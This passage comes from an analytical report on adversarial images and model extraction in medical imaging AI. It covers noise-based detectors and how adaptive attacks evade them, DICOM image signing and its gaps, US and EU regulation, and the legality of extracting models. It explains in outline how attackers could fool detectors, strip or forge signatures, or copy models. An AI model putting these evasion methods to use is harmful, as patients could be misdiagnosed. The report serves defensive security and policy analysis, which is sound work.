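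Levy and colleagues conclude that all state-of-the-art defences for medical imaging fail to provide any security, but five examples can't support so broad a claim. None of the five was plain adversarial training like that used by Joel and colleagues. The ensemble was trained partly on adversarial images, but Levy and colleagues don't say which attack produced them, and Tramèr and colleagues found that training on a weak attack leaves a model open to stronger ones.

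### A detector that claims to rule out adaptive attacks

Four years later, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, presented a detector for radiological images that adds weak random noise to an image and compares the model's output before and after. The noise should hardly affect the output for a clean image, but should disrupt an adversarial pattern and move the output back towards the right answer. The detector flags an image if the model's output moves by more than twice the standard deviation of the movements seen in clean images.

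The detector was tested on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, with three network architectures and four standard attacks. On average it caught 94.8% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. The 99.8% detection rate in the paper's abstract is the best result from the 36 combinations of image type, architecture and attack; the worst is 81.7%.

These averages exclude images that the model had already misclassified and attacks that failed. Excluding failed attacks is reasonable, since they harm nobody. For one chest X-ray model, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also report a detection rate of 86.1% for all 624 test images. They chose the noise strength after seeing which one worked best, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should.

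It matters more that each repeated attack stopped as soon as the model's answer changed. This left the altered image only just across the decision boundary, where a little noise can easily push it back. A real attacker has no reason to stop there and could push the image further across, where noise is less likely to reverse the change.

They write that the method's strengths include "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", arguing that noise destroys the attacker's pattern. But they didn't try to craft one, and an adaptive attack has already defeated a very similar detector. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) described that detector, which also added noise and measured how the model's outputs changed. The paper reported that it caught 99% of attacks on small photographs, with under 1% false alarms, and said that even an attacker who knew about the detector couldn't evade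 it.

Tramèr and colleagues reduced that detector's success rate to 0% with images that fooled the model every time. They had noticed that the detector relied on standard attacks producing images that are either unusually close to the decision boundary or classified with unusual confidence. They therefore made images that the model treated like ordinary members of the wrong class, with normal confidence and normal stability under noise. The 2026 paper cites neither work.

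The newer detector might hold up better, because its noise is typically about three times as strong as the largest pixel change its attackers could make in most of the tests. The advantage is smaller than that ratio suggests, because random noise mostly cancels out, as in the linear pneumonia example. Real networks react more to noise than that linear model does, but the evaluation doesn't show that an attacker couldn't allow for the noise. The 94.8% figure applies to attackers who don't know about the detector.

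### Signing the image

Levy and colleagues recommend that hospitals secure their networks and use digital signatures instead of relying on defences inside the model. Checking a signature reveals any change to the signed file, even though the check can't distinguish an adversarial pattern from anatomy.

The scanner computes a hash, a short code that depends on every pixel. It encrypts the hash with a private key that only the scanner holds, and stores the result in the DICOM file as the signature. Just before analysis, the AI software computes the hash again, decrypts the signature with the scanner's public key, and compares the two hashes. If someone has changed even one pixel by one grey level, the hashes won't match. The method works equally well against adversarial noise and forged tumours, and doesn't reduce diagnostic accuracy. It would have exposed changes made by a device like the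 one Mirsky and colleagues attached between a CT scanner and the PACS.

DICOM's *Supplement 41* introduced digital signatures because encrypting a connection protects an image only in transit. It described them as a first step, not as comprehensive security. DICOM (2024) defines an optional "creator" signature that a scanner can add to every image. The signature must cover the pixels and equipment details but need not cover the patient's name or identity number, so an intruder might be able to assign a genuine image to the wrong patient without invalidating the signature.

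The standard also has signatures for later stages. Under DICOM (2026), a technician or physician who approves an image can have the software sign what they saw. In a use case from DICOM (2024), the archive signs a list of all the images in an examination. This signature would reveal a later change to the set, but not an alteration made before the images reached the archive.

DICOM (2026) still permits the old hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers can construct two different files with the same hash. This isn't the most urgent weakness, because altering an existing scan without changing its hash is much harder. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, proposes newer algorithms.

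Few hospitals seem to use these defences. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, Benoît Desjardins explains that hospitals can't use most of DICOM's security features because manufacturers haven't implemented them. *Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging* likewise describes many protective measures as not in common use. Both sources give experts' impressions, and neither provides a count of scanners that sign their images.

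Even when scanners sign their images, the receiving software must treat unsigned images as suspect, because an attacker can delete the signature. The software also needs a trusted list of the hospital's scanners, because an attacker can sign an altered image with a different key and attach a matching certificate. Under DICOM, each site decides how to issue and check certificates.

Legitimate processing causes more trouble, because compressing an image, cropping it or adjusting its brightness changes the file, and the scanner's signature no longer matches. Zhang and colleagues note in their draft that some compressed formats allow software to divide the pixel data differently, which can invalidate a signature even though the picture is the same. For permitted changes of format, DICOM (2026) has the system that forwards the image check the old signature, remove it if it may have become invalid,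 and add a new one. The AI software then has to trust that system as well as the scanner. If that system is the PACS, an intruder who controls it can alter an image and have the PACS sign it.

A signature also can't reveal anything that happened before the scanner signed the image. A scanner running malicious software would sign an adversarial image just as it would a real one. A signature also wouldn't expose the attack on MRI measurements by Buğday and colleagues, in which the false detail appears when the scanner reconstructs the picture. An intruder on the AI server could also change the image after the software has checked the signature.

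Fraud is harder to defend against because the person submitting the image may own the scanner. If a clinic alters a photograph after the camera has signed it, an insurer that checks the signature will detect the change. But if the clinic issues its own certificates, it can sign the altered version. To prevent this, the insurer would need signatures made with keys that the manufacturer had locked inside the device. Even then, the clinic could photograph an altered print and get a valid signature.

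## What regulators and the law require

Few scanners digitally sign their images, and hospitals can't add that feature themselves. Manufacturers are more likely to add such protections if regulators require them. In the United States, the binding law covers cybersecurity in general, and the FDA's advice on adversarial images and model theft is only a draft. A European Union law explicitly covers adversarial images, but its requirements won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

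### The US cybersecurity law

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It applies to any "cyber device", a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), even a USB port counts as an ability to connect, so almost any imaging product is likely to qualify.

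A manufacturer that applies to sell a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities after the sale, and a software bill of materials, which lists the product's software components. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and offer patches on a regular cycle for ordinary vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones. Failing to maintain the processes or offer the patches is a prohibited act under the statute that sets these requirements.

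These duties begin when a manufacturer files an application, so they don't apply to a product the FDA authorised earlier until its manufacturer files again. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the FDA's list had 521 AI devices in October 2022. Mesko counted 1,614 in September 2026, so roughly a third of the list predates the law, although some manufacturers of those older devices have probably filed for newer versions since.

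Section 524B mentions neither adversarial images nor model theft.

### The FDA's final guidance

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance is final but not binding, so manufacturers can meet the law in other ways. The current version dates from 3 February 2026. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes this version as the type of reissue the FDA uses for minor changes, in this case to match new quality-management rules.

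Much of the FDA's general advice applies to adversarial images. It recommends that manufacturers assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay data. Mirsky and colleagues' device beside the CT scanner gave an attacker much the same control. The FDA also tells manufacturers to verify that nobody has modified incoming data, which for an imaging model would mean checking a signature on each image. It adds that this check doesn't establish that the data are valid, so a correctly signed image from a dishonest clinic would still pass.

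The FDA's approach to risk also makes it harder to dismiss adversarial attacks for lack of known cases. The agency believes the likelihood of a security incident can't be calculated from past data, and wants manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. It recommends a separate analysis of attacks that could harm many patients at once. Its example is bedside monitors that all restart together, but a reusable noise pattern added to every X-ray before it reaches a model would also fit.

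Several of the recommended protections would hinder extraction. Manufacturers should close the ports that engineers use for testing, put tamper-evident seals on the device and consider protected hardware. They should also explain how to wipe proprietary software from a device before disposal. A discarded hospital server might otherwise still hold a model's weights.

The FDA's advice on confidentiality covers only data whose disclosure could lead to patient harm. Model weights probably belong in this category, because an attacker who has them can compute adversarial images far more reliably, although a vendor might argue that losing the weights harms only the vendor.

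The FDA recommends vulnerability scans, tests with unexpected inputs, and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. It asks how independent the testers were, how long they worked and what they found. It also recommends that manufacturers repeat security tests after release, for example once a year.

One part of the guidance seems poorly suited to AI. The FDA expects less security documentation for changes it considers unlikely to affect cybersecurity, including algorithm changes that leave the software's structure and connections alone. Retraining a model appears to fit that description, but it can greatly change how easy the model is to attack, as adversarial training did in Joel and colleagues' work. A vendor following the guidance might not test for this.

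### The FDA's draft on AI

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, which it described as neither final nor for implementation (FDA, 2025). The agency put finalising the guidance on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. It then moved this to its top-priority list for fiscal 2027, published on 1 October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The guidance was therefore still a draft in October 2026, and the FDA aims to finalise it in September 2027.

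In the draft, the FDA defines model evasion as altering inputs so that a model classifies them wrongly, and model stealing as using forged or altered data to replicate a model or infer details of it. The definition of stealing covers the attack by Shen and colleagues, who sent altered photographs to a report generator, but not the one by Raj and colleagues, who copied RadFormer with real ultrasound frames. It also leaves out the simplest method, reading the weights from a file or from memory.

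At a minimum, the FDA wants manufacturers to explain how penetration testing and fuzz testing address the model's risks. Fuzz testing sends malformed data to a program to see whether it fails. An adversarial X-ray is a well-formed file, and random changes to an image usually do little, so a fuzz test would almost certainly miss the model's vulnerability to adversarial images. A penetration tester could find it, but only by deliberately attacking the model as well as the software around it.

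To counter evasion, the FDA suggests adversarial training and strict checks that inputs follow the expected pattern. It asks manufacturers to explain how they manage any loss of accuracy. The input checks would stop an unrelated photograph, but probably not an altered chest X-ray. The draft lists no protections against model stealing. It does suggest watermarking, but misplaces it under forged data that causes overfitting or bias.

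The draft also asks manufacturers to report measures of ordinary performance, such as AUC, sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals. Where the risk justifies it, they should also test how foreseeable changes in its inputs affect the model's performance. The draft doesn't ask for similar evidence of accuracy under attack. For software that helps clinicians read images, the main evidence is typically a study comparing their performance with and without it. Such a study includes only the errors the model makes naturally, so it can't show how clinicians would respond if an attacker made the model miss an obvious cancer.

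### European law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. They must also specify the IT security measures a hospital needs to run the product, such as protection against unauthorised access. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body checks compliance before sale. The regulation doesn't mention adversarial images, but a notified body could reasonably treat resistance to them as part of the state of the art.

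Article 15 of the AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Vendors must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI. The article's examples include "adversarial examples or model evasion" and "confidentiality attacks". The Act doesn't define "confidentiality attacks", but the term probably covers model extraction.

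The EU AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk if it is or contains AI and needs a notified body's assessment, which includes most imaging models. The high-risk duties for such products were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, but the EU has postponed them. The amendments were published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament gives the new date for AI in products under existing safety law as 2 August 2028 and says the delay allows time to prepare the necessary standards and support.

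An earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to "stand-alone" systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that these are systems for a list of uses in fields such as employment, education and migration. The term doesn't refer to software sold without a machine, so radiology software sold on its own normally falls under the August 2028 date. Software for triaging emergency patients may be an exception, because emergency triage is on the stand-alone list.

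The requirements due to apply in 2028 could still change. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), written shortly before the amendments became law, describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would make the medical device rules the primary framework for these products. If it passes, Article 15 might affect imaging models only indirectly. The 2024 Act also exempts products already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly.

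In June 2025 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board issued non-binding joint guidance on how the two laws fit together. The guidance predates the amendments. Under it, both laws apply to a high-risk medical device, and the manufacturer can cover both in one set of technical documents.

### A British code and an international standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) is voluntary and covers AI in general, but it is more specific about extraction. Under the code, developers who let customers query a model should limit attacks made through that access, for example by capping the query rate. They should also check that the model's outputs don't let users work out non-public details of the model or its training data. Neither measure would protect a model that runs on the attacker's own phone.

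ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard, describes how to assess a neural network's robustness using formal methods, the approach behind certified bounds. It does not set a minimum level of robustness that a chest X-ray model has to meet.

### The requirements compared

| Text | Status in late 2026 | What the vendor must or should show before sale | Who acts on a weakness found later | Robustness figure |
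|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Binding | A vulnerability plan, secure processes and a list of components | The manufacturer, by offering patches | None |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, not binding | An analysis of threats, and security tests | The manufacturer, with information for users | None |
| FDA draft on AI | Draft, not binding | How testing addresses AI-specific risks | The manufacturer, if it monitors performance | None |
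| Medical Device Regulation | Binding | State-of-the-art development, including security | The manufacturer, which must also report serious incidents | None |
| AI Act | In force, but device duties start in August 2028 | Measures against adversarial images, where appropriate | The vendor and the hospital | The tested level, with no minimum |

The AI Act differs most from the others in what it will require of hospitals. A hospital will have to monitor any high-risk system it uses. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the vendor and the authorities. US law requires the manufacturer to offer a patch, but section 524B doesn't require the hospital to install it.

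Patching works better for ordinary software flaws than for adversarial images. If a researcher shows that a model misreads altered X-rays, the vendor can't fix the problem by correcting a line of code. Retraining takes time, may reduce accuracy and leaves the new model open to other alterations. The vendor could also argue that nearly every neural network has this weakness, so its product has no particular vulnerability to fix. A quicker remedy would be to control who can send images to the model, or to reject unsigned images if the scanners can sign them.

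The AI Act also comes closest to requiring a robustness figure. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at which the vendor tested the system, and the technical documents must describe the metrics used for robustness. However, the Act mostly defines robustness as the ability to cope with errors and faults, and covers attacks under cybersecurity. A vendor might therefore report accuracy on blurred or noisy scans but describe its protection against attackers without giving a figure.

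Regulators would find it hard to set a useful minimum for robustness. Tramèr and colleagues designed better attacks that defeated defences with good reported results, so a vendor could pass a simple threshold by testing with weak attacks. Regulators would have to specify the perturbation size, the intensity scale it is measured on and what the attacker knows, and require testers to adapt their attacks to the product's defences. Requiring vendors to publish the result of such a test, without setting a pass mark, seems more practical. Many models would score close to zero, which a hospital would want to know before letting software file reports that no radiologist checks.

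### What manufacturers' risk assessments may miss

Elnawawy and colleagues examined 20 FDA-authorised AI devices from 13 medical specialties. For each one, they looked for published attacks on that type of model, known flaws in the equipment that supplies its data, and any sign that the manufacturer had considered those flaws. They found no security or risk guideline for 11 of the 20.

The clearest imaging example is IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs. Its manufacturer had considered malware, data integrity and attempts to make the service unavailable. But the photographs come from a Topcon camera sold with a computer running Windows 7, which has known flaws that attackers can exploit remotely. Malware on that computer could alter a photograph before it reached the model, and securing the diagnostic software alone wouldn't prevent this. The same camera can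 also supply images to Iris, another retinal system in the sample.

The study by Elnawawy and colleagues shows how easily a manufacturer can make its risk assessment too narrow by considering only its own software. In its current guidance, the FDA tells manufacturers to include connected devices and hospital networks. The researchers also conclude that many manufacturers don't evaluate security at all, but their evidence is too weak to support this. They relied on public summaries and company websites, and a manufacturer may give the FDA security documents that never become public. They also chose devices with enough public information to study, and all 20 predate section 524B.

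They demonstrated the attack on a public model that predicts blood glucose, as a stand-in for a diabetes app whose design is secret, and didn't attack any of the 20 products. They replaced sensor readings with values in the high range, and in some tests every normal reading led to a false prediction of high blood sugar. This is closer to forging a scan than to adding faint noise, because the false readings themselves indicate high blood sugar.

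### Is extracting a model legal?

The legal consequences of extracting a model depend on how someone obtains it and what they agreed to beforehand. Software licences commonly forbid reverse engineering, so a customer who extracts a model may be in breach of contract. A thief who never accepted the licence isn't bound by it, but may be breaking other laws.

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A company that ships its model in an unencrypted file, as many app developers do, may struggle to show that it took such steps. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 permits reverse engineering of a product obtained honestly. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive also permits studying and taking apart a product one lawfully possesses, unless a contract or other valid duty restricts this. Theft, bribery and an employee's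 breach of a duty of secrecy remain unlawful.

The law is less clear on copying a model through queries. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a program had collected millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A US appeals court held that taking so much data could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. A vendor could similarly argue that 5,000 ordinary-looking queries amount to theft when someone uses them to train a copy of its model. But the case concerned a database, so it doesn't settle the question for neural networks.

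It is also unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. Training produces them automatically, and courts haven't settled whether they have a human author or count as a computer program. The software around the weights is usually copyrighted. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids even the device's owner from breaking the encryption that protects this software.

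Security researchers have an exemption from that ban, which the US Copyright Office last renewed in October 2024 for three years. The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have the computer owner's permission, and must work in a way that avoids harm. Testing whether a model can be extracted from a radiology product would seem to qualify if a hospital agreed to the test and the machine wasn't treating patients. In the same review, the office turned down a broader exemption for research on generative AI.

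The exemption removes only one legal risk. A vendor could still sue for breach of licence, and reading a model from a computer without permission may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under that act, but that doesn't stop a company from suing. The EU's Software Directive partly protects European researchers, because it prevents a licence from barring a lawful user from observing and testing how a program works. Decompiling the program is subject to stricter limits, and each country has its own computer crime law.

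These rules probably deter honest researchers more than dangerous attackers. Someone prepared to harm a patient or defraud an insurer is already risking prison, and breaching a licence adds little to that risk. A university that wants to test a radiology product has to consider its lawyers' advice and its reputation, which may be part of why the published extraction studies concern phone apps. Vendors could help by giving written permission for such tests. Section 524B also requires a disclosure procedure, which at least gives researchers somewhere to report what they find.

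### Publishing a model's design or keeping it secret

In its draft guidance, the FDA recommends that the public summary of an AI device name the class of model, such as a convolutional network or a transformer, and describe the size and source of its training data. Manufacturers can leave out trade secrets. Bortsova and colleagues advise disclosing less, because adversarial images made with an attacker's surrogate model are more likely to fool the target when the two models share an architecture and training data.

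Secrecy also makes independent testing harder. Elnawawy and colleagues had to guess the type of algorithm in six of the 20 devices they studied, and Levy and colleagues had to rebuild one defence without its designers' code. Hospitals also need information about training data to judge whether a model learned from patients like their own. Security engineers generally avoid relying on a secret design, because a company can replace a leaked password easily but can't quickly replace the design of an authorised medical device.

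Withholding details is most justified when the model runs on the vendor's own servers. An attacker who can't reach the weights or send many queries has to build a surrogate from public information, so withholding details gives the vendor some protection. For a phone app with a readable model file, keeping the architecture out of the public summary achieves almost nothing. Hospital software falls in between, because an administrator may be able to read the model while an outsider can't.

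Some details about a model are safer to disclose than others. Saying that it is a convolutional network helps an attacker very little, since that describes most imaging models of the past decade. Naming the exact public network the developers started from helps much more, because adversarial images computed on that network may also fool the product, as in Huang and Chen's skin-cancer example. But hospitals have good reason to want the same information, because an attack on a widely used foundation model may put every product built on it at risk. It isn't clear whether the software bill of materials has to list a pretrained network as a component.

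A reasonable compromise would be for vendors to publish the class of model, a summary of the data and the results of attack tests, and to give the exact architecture and starting network only to regulators, independent testers and hospitals that agree to keep them confidential. Some details would eventually leak, so vendors should test their products as if attackers knew them. In Europe, this compromise would require more openness than the Medical Device Regulation, which requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and the highest-risk class of devices, and so leaves out many imaging models.
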